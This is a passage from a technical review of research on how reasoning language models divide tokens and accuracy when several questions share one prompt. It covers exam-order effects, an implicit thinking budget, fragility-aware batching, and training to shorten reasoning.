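partial correlation = (r_EP − r_ED × r_PD) / √((1 − r_ED²)(1 − r_PD²))

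In this formula, E is effort, P is position and D is difficulty. If effort correlates at −0.40 with position and 0.30 with difficulty, and position and difficulty correlate at −0.20 because later questions are slightly easier, then the correlation between effort and position, corrected for difficulty, is about −0.36. Difficulty accounts for a little of the apparent effect of position.

| | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 20 |
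|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and position | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Effort and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Effort and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Solving order and position | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Coverage, five open models | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| Coverage, DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 64% | 45% | 23% |
| Coverage, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 64% | 48% | 29% |

Models mostly answered the exam questions in the order printed, and how many points a question was worth had almost no effect on how much they wrote for it. In 20-question exams, the open models worked on about eight questions and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on fewer than five. Harder questions received more tokens, but the difference was smaller in longer exams. Fan and colleagues take this to mean that models keep working on a hard question once they have started it, rather than planning to give it more tokens.

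The correlation of −0.48 between effort and position in the table is good evidence that models neglect later questions, but it doesn't show that they put too much effort into the early ones they reach, as the paper's term "front-loading" suggests. A model that works in order and gives every question equal effort until the budget runs out would also produce a negative correlation. If it gave equal effort to the first 8 of 20 questions and none to the rest, the correlation would be about −0.85, much stronger than the one in the table.

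When the token budget can't cover every question, neglecting some makes sense if they are the right ones. Fan and colleagues treat the choice as a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pack the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. The budget is the capacity, the points are the value and the tokens needed are the weight. They estimated the weight by giving each model every question alone, with up to 40,960 tokens. A 12-point question that took 3,000 tokens is worth 4 points per thousand tokens, which makes it a worse choice than a 5-point question that took 1,000. A question that the model got wrong when given it alone counts as worth nothing.

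They then compared the questions each model had worked on with the same number of best-value questions. In exams with ten questions and random point values, arranged from easy to hard, the overlap averaged 59%, the same as a random choice would give. The overlap with the earliest questions was 76%. About 32% of the reasoning tokens went to questions the model had failed when given them alone. The model had tried each question alone only once, so some of those failures were probably bad luck.

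### When the hard questions come first

Fan and colleagues also reordered the same questions and changed their point values. In the harshest version, the hardest questions came first and were worth the least, so a good exam-taker would start at the end. DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro mostly answered in the printed order. Flash scored 16 percentage points lower, and Pro 19 percentage points lower, than when the same questions, with the same point values, ran from easy to hard.

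The open models generally lost little or nothing, and most of them changed their behaviour. The next table shows the correlation between solving order and position when the hardest questions came first. The two columns differ only in the points.

| Model | Equal points | More points for easier questions |
|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| R1-14B | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.34 | 0.12 |
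| Qwen3-32B | 0.26 | −0.25 |

Qwen3-32B tended to work backwards through the list when the easy questions worth the most points were at the end. The Qwen models and R1-14B apparently respond to points when the valuable questions are also the easy ones, though they hardly respond when points vary at random. Fan and colleagues' conclusion that models are insensitive to value therefore seems too strong for these models.

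Models followed the order even more strictly on code. In exams made from CRUXEval-O, where the task is to predict what a short Python function returns, the correlation between solving order and position was 0.99. The budget was 3,000 tokens, about three times what solving one question alone typically takes. Models worked on 49% to 60% of the questions in ten-question exams and 21% to 23% in twenty-question exams, so doubling the length of the exam slightly reduced the number of questions they worked on.

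### Does it help to ask for a plan?

Telling the model to plan helped in some cases. When Fan and colleagues reminded models that questions differ in difficulty and told them to allocate the budget wisely, the open models' coverage on 20-question mathematics exams rose from 40% to 54%. A hint that the model could skip questions raised coverage only to 45%, and a suggestion to recheck answers lowered it to 37%. The planning prompt also raised DeepSeek-V4 Flash's coverage from 23% to 33%, but it had no effect on Pro or on the code exams.

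The extra coverage wasn't concentrated on any particular kind of question. The open models' solving order still followed position (0.60, compared with 0.64 without the instruction), and the correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. Better coverage doesn't guarantee a better score, because a model can start more questions but finish fewer.

Planning is itself a hard task. In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) had 20 models commit to a plan before solving anything, and tested ten of them both with and without extended reasoning. Each model saw about 30 problems and chose which to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to give each one. Its token budget was half of what it had used to solve the problems one by one. They scored the plan against the model's own earlier solutions, on a scale where 0 matches a random order and 1 matches a planner who knows in advance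 how many tokens each problem will take and how each attempt will turn out.

The average score was 0.10, barely better than random, when only the choice and order of problems counted. It fell to −0.60 when the token allocations were binding. Giving each chosen problem an equal share of the budget recovered 57% of the drop, so the models' own estimates were worse than no estimates. Planning remained poor even when the list contained only problems the model had already solved individually.

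The binding version is harsh because a problem that once took 1,000 tokens earns no credit with an allocation of 900, even though the model might have finished in 900 if it had to. Negative scores are also easy to get because the random order used for comparison doesn't require predicting how many tokens each problem will take. The 0.10 is therefore better evidence than a negative score that models are poor at picking questions.

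Writing a plan also uses up tokens. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave models three problems of very different difficulty to answer in order within 1,024 tokens. With the problems in mixed order, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved an average of 0.60 problems out of three, and 0.40 when it had to write a plan first.

Training worked much better. Zhao and colleagues taught the same model to predict how many tokens each problem would take, or to skip it, and then rewarded it for correct answers with accurate predictions. The model went from solving 0.60 problems to 1.13 in mixed order, and from 0.49 to 1.12 with the harder problems early. Most of the gain came from the second and third problems. A version trained only for correct answers did slightly better at a cap of 1,024 tokens (1.21 in mixed order), but the predictions helped at a cap of 512, where the model solved 0.97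 problems with them and 0.80 without.

Training on combined problems can also help without such a tight cap. In *R-HORIZON*, R1-7B solved all eight problems in a chain from MATH500 11.8% of the time. Training on single problems lowered this to 8.4%, while training on chains of four raised it to 50.6%. Accuracy on single problems stayed at around 95% after either kind of training.

### Running out of tokens or losing track

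Because Pan and colleagues put each question in every position, they can attribute differences between positions to position itself. Their reordering test also shows that order affects accuracy. But they didn't vary only how much a model wrote about the first question. Their evidence that writing at length about it causes the later errors comes from comparing models, which differ in many other ways. R1-7B may both write too much about the first question and fail the later ones because it is a weaker model.

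Fan and colleagues kept the questions fixed and changed their order and points, so they can attribute the drop in the DeepSeek-V4 models' scores to a bad order. A model that works in order under a hard cap will leave the last questions unanswered if it runs out of budget. The researchers didn't run the same exams without a budget, so they can't say how many of the later questions a model would have neglected anyway.

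In one of the paper's comparisons, each question got its own prompt and an equal share of the token budget, and the total scores were compared with those from the combined exam. With five questions, the combined exam scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average, and with ten it scored 0.4 lower. With twenty, it scored 5.0 lower, and all seven models did worse. On short exams, the questions may not interfere with one another, or the freedom to move tokens between them may make up for any interference. The loss at twenty could come from poor token allocation or from interference, because separate prompts remove both.

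Zhao and colleagues provide a rough test of how much a token limit contributes to the effect of question order. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the untrained Qwen model solved 20.0% of problems in mixed order and 16.3% with the harder ones early. With 4,096 tokens, it solved 22.6% and 21.3%, so about two-thirds of the gap disappeared. For that small model, which doesn't write long reasoning traces, most of the harm from a bad order came from running out of tokens. The reasoning models that Pan and colleagues tested did no better with a higher limit, so something else must be limiting them. They may shorten their reasoning on each question as the list grows, even when nothing forces them to. Later experiments found this effect on questions that models could already solve alone.

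## Questions already solved alone: reasoning shrinks as tasks are added

Models fail many competition problems even when each is asked alone, so it is hard to tell how much adding other problems to the prompt lowers accuracy. To control for this, Li and colleagues tested each model only on questions it had already solved alone. Accuracy still fell when the questions were combined in one prompt, and the models reasoned less about each question as the number of questions grew.

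### Choosing questions a model can solve

The researchers gave each model every question alone three times and kept only the questions it got right every time. They then combined 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these questions from the same dataset in one prompt, and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy in new runs where it got each question alone.

The baseline needs new runs because a model passes the test on some questions by luck. A model that solves a question 80% of the time has a 51% chance of passing by solving it three times in a row (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), but it will still fail that question in an average of one out of five later runs.

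The eight datasets range from questions that need almost no reasoning to competition mathematics. Li and colleagues built two of them, a set of 1,000 integrals and OneWordQA, which has 1,548 factual questions with one-word or numeric answers, such as the capital of a country or the atomic number of an element. They tested seven open models on all eight datasets: Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, the newer Qwen3.8-27B, and three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, including R1-7B. They also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at medium effort, but only on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions.

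### How much accuracy fell

Every model lost accuracy on the GPQA Diamond questions it had solved when asked one at a time. The models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs lost the most. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points with ten questions per prompt.

The researchers also ran combined prompts on the full datasets, which include questions the models often fail. The next table shows the results with six questions per prompt, averaged over the models.

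| Dataset | Output tokens per question, alone | Change in accuracy at *k* = 6 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 5,802 | −10.5 |
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions in 19 subjects) | 1,188 | −7.5 |
| MATH500 (mixed mathematics) | 3,329 | −5.7 |
| Integrals | 2,416 | −2.5 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 952 | −2.3 |
| OneWordQA (single facts) | 349 | +1.9 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions needing a few common-sense steps) | 503 | +2.4 |

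The table omits the eighth dataset, 60 problems from the AIME competition, because the researchers didn't report a comparable figure. Accuracy fell on nearly every AIME problem when a prompt contained as few as three problems.

Models also did no worse on OneWordQA and StrategyQA in the main test, which used questions they had solved alone. On the full datasets, most models did slightly better with six questions per prompt than with one, probably because they overthink easy questions asked alone, as Srivastava and colleagues had found.

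Claude Opus 5 lost only 0.9 points on the full set of GPQA Diamond questions at *k* = 6, compared with 7 points on the selected questions at *k* = 10. Including questions that the model fails alone lowers the average loss, since they have little accuracy to lose, but the effect is small because Opus 5 gets about nine in ten of the full set right alone. Most of the gap must come from the larger *k*, from chance, or from the mix of subjects, which the researchers evened out in the main test. For someone who sends the model half a dozen hard questions at once, 0.9 points is probably the better estimate of the loss.

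The token limit explains little of the loss. With ten GPQA Diamond questions per prompt, the average response used 8% of the available tokens, and only 0.2% of all combined-prompt responses on that dataset hit the limit. The highest rate was 4.8%, on AIME. Unreadable answers were also rare on most datasets, but R1-Qwen3-8B, one of the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, often broke the required format in combined prompts. Its OneWordQA score fell from 81.5% to 28.6% for this reason, and it is excluded from the OneWordQA average in the table. It also produced most of the unreadable answers on MMLU-Redux, so formatting errors account for part of the 7.5-point loss there.

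### The implicit budget

To measure how much a model reasons about each question, Li and colleagues put a tag such as "Q01" before each one and told the model to write the tag whenever it turned to that question. They assigned the text after each tag to the question it named, much as Fan and colleagues did with their exams. It is hard to tell where the reasoning about the last question ends because no tag follows it, so they added an ungraded dummy question at the end of every prompt.

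Reasoning on almost every question got shorter as *k* grew, although nothing in the prompt limited its length. Li and colleagues describe the decline with a power law. If *T*(1) is the number of reasoning tokens a question gets alone and *T*(*k*) the number it gets in a prompt with *k* questions, then

*T*(*k*) ≈ *T*(1) × *k*^*m*

where *m* is a negative number that depends on the model and the dataset. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line, log(*T*(*k*)/*T*(1)) ≈ *m* log *k*, and the researchers estimate *m* as the slope of that line. The median slope was −0.54. At *k* = 10, each question then keeps 10^(−0.54), or about 29%, of its isolated length, so a trace of 8,000 tokens shrinks to about 2,300.

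| Questions per prompt | Share of reasoning kept | Tokens for a question that takes 8,000 alone | Total for *k* such questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 55% | 4,400 | 13,300 |
| 6 | 38% | 3,000 | 18,200 |
| 10 | 29% | 2,300 | 23,100 |
| 20 | 20% | 1,600 | 31,700 |

Li and colleagues call this an *implicit thinking budget*, although the total amount of reasoning grows with *k*. The median model's slope is about halfway between −1, which would mean a fixed total shared among the questions, and 0, which would mean that the model reasoned as long about each question in a list as it did alone.

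The slope ranges from −0.88 to −0.04 across all combinations of model and dataset. The next table gives each model's median over six datasets. R² measures how closely the points follow the line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Model | Median *m* | Share kept at *k* = 10 | Average R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −0.46 | 35% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.56 | 28% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.55 | 28% | 0.87 |
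| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.15 | 71% | 0.72 |
| R1-7B | −0.62 | 24% | 0.62 |
| R1-Llama-8B | −0.68 | 21% | 0.59 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | −0.61 | 25% | 0.55 |

The power law fits the Qwen3 models well and the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs only loosely. Each line is fitted to few points, since the researchers tested at most four values of *k* above 1. Qwen3.8-27B, the newest open model, shortens its reasoning far less than the others. It also lost the least accuracy of the open models on GPQA Diamond at *k* = 6 (4.0 points), so the problem may be shrinking as models improve.

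Models behave differently when the prompt sets an explicit budget. In Fan and colleagues' 20-question exams, which set one, the five open models wrote nothing on half of the questions. Without a budget, the models Li and colleagues tested named every question in 99.5% of traces on most datasets, though the instruction to write the tags probably helped. In prompts with 20 MATH500 problems, they wrote somewhat less about later questions, and most lost more accuracy on those questions. Qwen3.8-27B showed no such effect of position.

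### Why the same cut harms some questions and not others

Combining questions in one prompt shortened long and short reasoning traces by roughly the same factor, and the questions that took the most reasoning alone still got the most. But accuracy fell much more on the questions with long traces.

Li and colleagues explain this by slack, the reasoning that a model writes beyond what it needs. Suppose that one question takes 1,000 tokens alone but needs only 200, and another takes 8,000 but needs 5,000. With 10 questions in the prompt (*k* = 10), the first gets about 290 tokens and is still solved, while the second gets about 2,300 and is not. With a slope of −0.54, a question is still solved as long as *k* is no larger than (tokens used alone / tokens needed)^(1/0.54). That limit is 19 questions per prompt for the first question, whose ratio is 5, and two for the second, whose ratio is 1.6.

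The researchers inferred the slack from which questions failed and didn't measure how many tokens each question needs, so these minimums are hypothetical. *ConPress* (Deng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this slack in R1-7B by finding where the correct answer first appears in the model's reasoning when each question is asked alone. On MATH500, 44% of the reasoning came after that point, but on the much harder AIME25 only 9% did, which fits the idea that hard problems leave less to cut. Even on MATH500, a model that cut its reasoning by 71% would have to drop some of the work that leads to the answer.

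Long traces also tend to come from harder questions, where any disturbance may reduce accuracy more. The accuracy losses alone can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### Testing the cause with forced budgets

Li and colleagues tested whether shorter reasoning is enough to cause the loss. They gave the model a question alone and limited its reasoning to the number of tokens the same question had received in a combined prompt, plus an allowance for text that belonged to no particular question, such as checks of the answer format. When the reasoning reached that limit, they inserted the marker that ends it, and the model had to answer.

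Accuracy fell as the imposed reasoning budget shrank, and it fell most on questions that normally took long traces, as it did in combined prompts. Each question was asked alone, so a lack of reasoning can produce this pattern by itself. Forced stops lowered accuracy more than combined prompts did, presumably because they cut off a long argument midway, whereas in a combined prompt the model writes a shorter but complete argument.

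The test doesn't show that shorter reasoning causes all of the loss in combined prompts. To test that, the researchers would have had to restore the missing reasoning while keeping the other questions in the prompt, which they didn't try.

R1-7B's results on MATH500 suggest that shorter reasoning isn't the only cause of its losses. With six questions per prompt, it wrote 30% fewer tokens per question and lost 23.2 points, while R1-Qwen3-8B wrote 45% fewer and lost only 3.8. R1-7B may have had far less reasoning to spare, but some of its losses probably come from losing track of the questions. Pan and colleagues had already seen it skip and miscopy questions in combined prompts, and when a prompt contained three or more GPQA Diamond questions, it named them all in only 61.5% of its traces.

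### The same questions keep failing

A given model tends to lose accuracy on the same questions in different combined prompts, which would not happen if combining questions simply added random errors. Li and colleagues measured the accuracy loss on each question and found a correlation of 0.81 between different values of *k* within a single model, even though the questions had different neighbours and a different order each time. Between different models at the same *k*, the correlation was only 0.24.

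These figures include a correction for noise. Each loss is estimated from a limited number of runs, and random errors make two sets of losses look less alike than they are. The researchers measured each set twice and divided the raw correlation between conditions by √(*r*₁*r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are each set's correlation with its own repeat. If the raw correlation is 0.4 and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are both 0.5, the corrected value is 0.8.

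A *fragile task* for a model is a question it solves alone but tends to get wrong in a combined prompt. Different models mostly fail on different questions, so fragility depends on the model as well as the question. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which had the same kind of training, were more alike than most pairs, with a correlation of 0.56.

Training also affects how much accuracy a model loses for a given cut in reasoning. Li and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published versions from three stages of training. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate example responses. In the second, it learns from pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. In the third, it gets rewards for answers that a program can check.

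All three versions shortened their reasoning at about the same rate on GPQA Diamond, so this behavior was already present after the first stage. But the third version lost much less accuracy than the other two for the same reduction in reasoning. Practice on checkable problems may have taught it to reason effectively in fewer tokens, or may simply have made it better at the questions, so that it could reason less and still answer correctly. The first two versions mostly failed on the same questions. The third seemed to fail on a partly different set, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure.

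### Adding "1+1=?" cuts reasoning by almost half

Deng and colleagues had independently found the shortening and tested what triggers it. They added something after each mathematics question and measured how much shorter the reasoning on the original question became.

| Added to the prompt | R1-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| A statement | 15.1% shorter | 8.5% shorter |
| An empty slot for a second question | 17.3% | 14.6% |
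| An instruction to be concise | 23.3% | 24.6% |
| "1+1=?" | 43.3% | 49.3% |
| A hard mathematics question | 49.3% | 45.9% |

Adding a trivial second question, "1+1=?", shortened the reasoning about as much as adding a hard one, and much more than asking the model to be brief. This is hard to explain as the model dividing a limited number of tokens between questions, because the trivial question needs almost none. The reasoning seems to shrink because the prompt contains another question, however little work that question takes.

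In an extreme example, R1-7B was asked only "1+1=?" and reasoned about apples, toy cars, fingers and the number line before settling on 2. When the prompt also contained "1*1=?", it answered each question in a sentence or two.

The results also suggest that the power law misses a sharp initial drop. With a slope of −0.54, a question would keep 69% of its reasoning in a prompt with two questions and 33% in a prompt with eight. Deng and colleagues found that R1-7B kept 52% with two and 33% with eight, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking kept 49% and 37%. Adding the second question therefore reduced reasoning more than the power law predicts, and adding the next six reduced it less. Li and colleagues could not have seen this initial drop because their smallest combined prompt had three questions.

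The two groups got different results for R1-7B on mathematics. Li and colleagues' fit for MATH500 is almost flat, with a slope of −0.04, while Deng and colleagues found that reasoning traces became much shorter on similar questions. This may be partly because Li and colleagues calculated a ratio for each question, and some questions with short isolated traces got longer ones in combined prompts. A trace that grows from 200 tokens to 600 raises the average ratio a lot but barely changes the average length.

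Li and colleagues never mixed datasets in a prompt, so their results don't show what happens with a varied list. Deng and colleagues mixed science, programming and mathematics questions, and R1-7B's average reasoning trace still fell from 2,863 tokens with one question per prompt to 1,337 with four. Four other open models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, also shortened their reasoning on mathematics. Li and colleagues measured reasoning per question only in open models, so the evidence for Claude Opus 5 is indirect, namely an 18% fall in its total output per question at *k* = 6.

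### Grouping questions by how fragile they are

If a model's fragile tasks stay the same, a user can send them alone or in small groups and put the robust ones in large groups. Li and colleagues call this *fragility-aware batching*. For each question, they choose the group size *k* that gives the highest value of

expected change in accuracy + λ × (1 − cost)

where cost is the number of tokens per question at that size, as a share of the number when the question is asked alone, and λ (lambda) sets how much accuracy a saved token is worth.

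Suppose λ is 0.1 and the cost is 0.6 in groups of three and 0.3 in groups of ten. A robust question that loses nothing scores 0 alone, 0.04 in a group of three and 0.07 in a group of ten, so it goes in a group of ten. A fragile question that loses 2 points in a group of three and 20 in a group of ten scores 0.02 and −0.13, so it goes in a group of three. The researchers set λ as high as they could while keeping the expected average loss to about half a percentage point. A program then forms the groups without putting any question in a larger group than that question can tolerate.

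Across seven datasets, the method cut output tokens by 43% on average, and accuracy rose by 0.6 points. The average excludes AIME, where nearly every problem had to be sent on its own. Savings were largest on the datasets that need little reasoning (68% and 74%) and much smaller on MATH500 (10%). Grouping problems randomly in sixes saved more tokens, about 60%, but lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points on average.

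Users couldn't get the 43% saving on new questions. To find the fragile tasks, the researchers ran each question ten times at every group size and checked the answers, which takes far more computation than asking the question once and requires knowing the answer in advance.

They therefore trained a simple predictor for each model to estimate, from a question's text, how well the model will answer it in groups of different sizes. On questions it hadn't seen in training, the predictor saved 31% of tokens, and accuracy fell by at most half a point on any dataset. But much of that saving comes from OneWordQA and StrategyQA, where random groups do no harm anyway. On the other five datasets, the saving averaged about 16% and was largest for the integrals, probably because the form of an integral shows how much work it needs.

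For Claude Opus 5 on GPQA Diamond, grouping questions by measured fragility saved 24% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Grouping by the predictor saved only 0.5% and lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, which was worse than random groups of six on both counts. This predictor was trained on fewer runs than those for the open models. The token saving from measured fragility is more convincing than its accuracy advantage over random groups (0.4 points lost rather than 0.9), which could be chance because half a point is about one question out of 196.

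### Training on the shortened traces

Deng and colleagues used combined prompts to teach models to reason more briefly about single questions. Their method, ConPress, has the model answer three questions per prompt, splits the response into a separate reasoning trace for each question, and keeps the shortest trace that leads to a correct answer. It then trains the model to produce that trace when given the question alone.

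After training on about 8,000 such traces, Qwen3-4B-Thinking used 49% fewer tokens on average across five mathematics benchmarks and lost 0.6 points of accuracy. R1-7B used 34% fewer and lost no accuracy. For comparison, the researchers trained models on the shortest correct answer from several attempts at each problem alone. This reduced token use by only 6% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and not at all for R1-7B, so the combined prompts led the models to write short solutions that they rarely wrote when given one problem at a time.

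The trained models also cut more of their reasoning where more of it was unnecessary. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's reasoning shrank by 60% on MATH500 but by only 33% on AIME25, where its accuracy fell from 72.5% to 70.1%. Discarding wrong answers probably helps, because it removes the traces in which the model cut too much.

Deng and colleagues argue that training works better than combining questions when using the model. They found that R1-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90.2% to 55.8% with two questions per prompt. That figure looks unreliable, because Li and colleagues found a loss of only 3.9 points for the same model and dataset with six questions per prompt. A problem with the prompt or with how the answers were read from the output seems more likely than a real loss of 34 points on school arithmetic.

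Training on combined prompts can reduce the accuracy lost when models answer several problems at once. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models on groups of three problems with a shared limit of 5,120 tokens. They rewarded correct answers in the required format and did not penalize length. Before training, their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 85.0% of AMC23 competition problems when given one at a time and 22.5% when given five per prompt. After training, it solved 87.5% and 50.0%. It also used about half as many tokens on single AMC23 problems, but its accuracy on single MATH500 problems fell from 91.4% to 87.6%. A 4-billion-parameter model improved on all five benchmarks when given one problem at a time.

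### Why models shorten their reasoning

Li and colleagues say they don't know what causes the shortening. Deng and colleagues suggest that a list of questions makes concise continuations more likely as the model writes, without any explicit planning, but none of their experiments tests this directly.

There is some evidence that models set a rough length for their reasoning before they start. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it began to reason about a mathematics question. Predictions from a linear formula based on those numbers had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual length of the reasoning. The formula might only have picked up how hard the question was, so the researchers also changed the activations. They calculated the average difference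 in activations between hard and easy questions and subtracted a small multiple of it while the model worked. The reasoning got shorter and accuracy generally fell, while the length of the final answer stayed the same.

*Beyond the Opening* (2026) reports that replacing the first token of a reasoning trace, while leaving the rest of the opening unchanged, can make the remaining reasoning much longer. A combined prompt might lead the model to open with, for example, "First, I'll tackle the first question" instead of "Okay, so I need to figure out", and this could affect the rest of the reasoning.

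Adding a second question changes the length of the reasoning much more reliably than stating a length in the prompt. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on school arithmetic problems when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. The shortening caused by a second question therefore probably doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Sheng and colleagues' method could test one explanation by checking whether adding "1+1=?" shifts the activations towards those of an easier question before the reasoning begins.

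## One unrelated problem or text added: is shorter reasoning the whole cause?

A second problem makes a prompt longer as well as adding work, so models may shorten their reasoning because of the extra text rather than the extra question. In 2026, researchers separated the two by giving models the same problem in four settings:

- alone
- beside a second, independent problem, with an instruction to solve each separately
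- after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data
- after an earlier exchange about something else in the same conversation

Each problem in a pair appeared once first and once second. The token limit was 80,000, and only one model reached it, in under 2% of its responses.

### Accuracy on Olympiad problems

The main test used IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 short-answer problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Adding unrelated Shakespeare text alone lowered accuracy surprisingly much.

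| Model | Accuracy alone | Reasoning tokens alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 28,771 | 67.8% | 16,415 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 24,180 | 64.0% | 11,876 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 9,240 | 67.0% | 6,252 |

The choice of Shakespeare's plays as the added text doesn't explain the loss. When lemmas and proofs from Olympiad mathematics replaced the plays, Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.0% and gpt-oss-120b scored 63.5%, and both models reasoned slightly less than they had with the plays.

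A second problem did at least as much harm.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Points lost as first of two problems | Points lost as second of two problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 7.7 | 16.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 14.5 | 17.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 6.8 | 12.8 |

If shorter reasoning were the whole cause, accuracy should be lowest in the setting with the shortest reasoning, but this isn't true for Qwen3.5-27B. When given a second problem, the model wrote 20,165 tokens per problem. This is 70% of what it wrote for a problem alone, almost exactly the share that Li and colleagues' median power law gives for two questions. The model wrote less after Shakespeare text, 16,415 tokens, yet its accuracy was 67.8%, compared with an average of 62.4% on the pair.

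Shorter reasoning alone doesn't explain the losses, whether the tokens were split evenly or unevenly between the two problems. An uneven split could explain part of the extra loss, since nearly all of it falls on the second problem and 20,165 tokens is an average over both positions. But if the second problem got only 12,000 tokens, the first got about 28,000, nearly as many as it gets alone, and it still lost almost 8 points.

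The result doesn't hold for gpt-oss-120b, which averaged 64.0% both on the pairs and after the Shakespeare text. On these problems, there is no sign that a second task lowered its score more than a long irrelevant text did.

### The same comparison on programming problems

The researchers repeated the test on 1,055 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with less irrelevant text so the prompts would fit a smaller input limit. Where a cell has two figures, they are for the first and second problems of a pair.

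| Setting | Qwen3.5-27B: accuracy | Reasoning tokens | gpt-oss-120b: accuracy | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 87% | 22,837 | 89% | 10,666 |
| After irrelevant text | 85% | 17,429 | 88% | 7,173 |
| After an unrelated conversation | 81% | 6,222 | 83% | 6,156 |
| Beside a second problem | 78%, 78% | 16,302 | 51%, 86% | 7,675 |

Reasoning length explains Qwen3.5-27B's results less well here than on the Olympiad problems. When given a second problem, the model reasoned almost as long as it did after irrelevant text but scored 7 points lower. After an unrelated conversation, it reasoned less than half as long as it did with a second problem but scored 3 points higher. It was also equally accurate on the first and second problems in the pair, so neglect of the second problem can't explain the lower score.

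The 51% for gpt-oss-120b seems to have little to do with how long the model reasoned. The model solved 86% of the same problems when they came second, so it may often have left out the first program, or the grading software may have read only the last one.

Together, the two tests are good evidence that adding a second problem hurts Qwen3.5-27B in some way besides shortening its reasoning. For gpt-oss-120b, the only evidence of this is one suspicious number.

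### The missing checks

The researchers located the first candidate answer in each reasoning trace on the easier MATH500 problems to see whether models cut the work that leads to an answer or the checking that follows it. Given a problem alone, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 574 tokens before its first answer and 4,115 after it. With irrelevant text in the prompt, it wrote 516 before and 2,029 after, so 97% of the reduction came after the first answer. The share was also 97% for Gemma 4 31B, and 91% for an older model, Qwen3-32B.

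To test whether the surrounding text causes the model to stop early, the researchers removed the ends of reasoning traces and had the model continue from the same point with different text in the prompt. Qwen3-32B finished without further checks 21% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, and 46% of the time when it also contained the irrelevant text. In one trace, the model had concluded that 27 is the smallest positive cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. It went on to consider negative integers when given only the problem, but gave 27 as its final answer when the prompt also contained 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text.

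Because the reasoning up to that point is identical, the difference must come from the prompt. But the result is weaker in newer models. Qwen3.5-27B finished 12% of traces with the problem alone and 15% with irrelevant text added. For Gemma 4 31B, the shares were 35% and 36%. An earlier conversation raised the shares more, to 19% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. Yet irrelevant text shortened both models' traces more than an earlier conversation did, so stopping at that one point can't account for all of the shortening.

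In the same work, Qwen3-32B also became more confident. The researchers removed the last 64 tokens of each trace and had the model rate how likely its partial solution was to be correct. It chose the top rating, "almost certain", for 62% of traces with the problem alone and 90% with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The change is smaller than it looks because the model nearly always chose one of the top two ratings, and the text mostly moved it from the second-highest to the highest. On a scale from 0 to 99, the share of top scores rose only from 86% to 90%. More confidence would give the model less reason to check its solution, though the experiment doesn't show that confidence causes it to stop.

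### How much accuracy the checks are worth

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems and found that over 90% of the checking between one candidate answer and the next left the answer unchanged. All the reasoning after the first answer raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points, depending on the model. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points on average, with drops of 3.0 points on MATH500 and 5.8 on the harder AIME2025.

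*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the narrower category of checks on results the model had already derived, wherever they appeared in the trace. Between 85% and 95% of these checks only confirmed the earlier work. Suppressing all of them shortened the traces by 11% to 13% and lowered scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points.

If Olympiad problems resemble AIME2025 in this respect, losing every check after the first answer would lower the score by about 6 points. Qwen3.5-27B kept some of those checks, yet its score fell by 6.7 points, close to that estimate, when the problem followed Shakespeare text, and by 12.1 points, about twice the estimate, when a second problem was added.

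Reasoning on hard problems also has less to spare, as Deng and colleagues' results suggested. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer saved only 23% of its tokens on AIME2025. Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning on Olympiad problems shrank by 43% when Shakespeare's text came first, so it probably lost some of the work that leads to an answer as well as some checking. The researchers identified which part of the reasoning was cut in traces from the easier set, where nearly all of the spare reasoning is checking.

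### Putting the reasoning back

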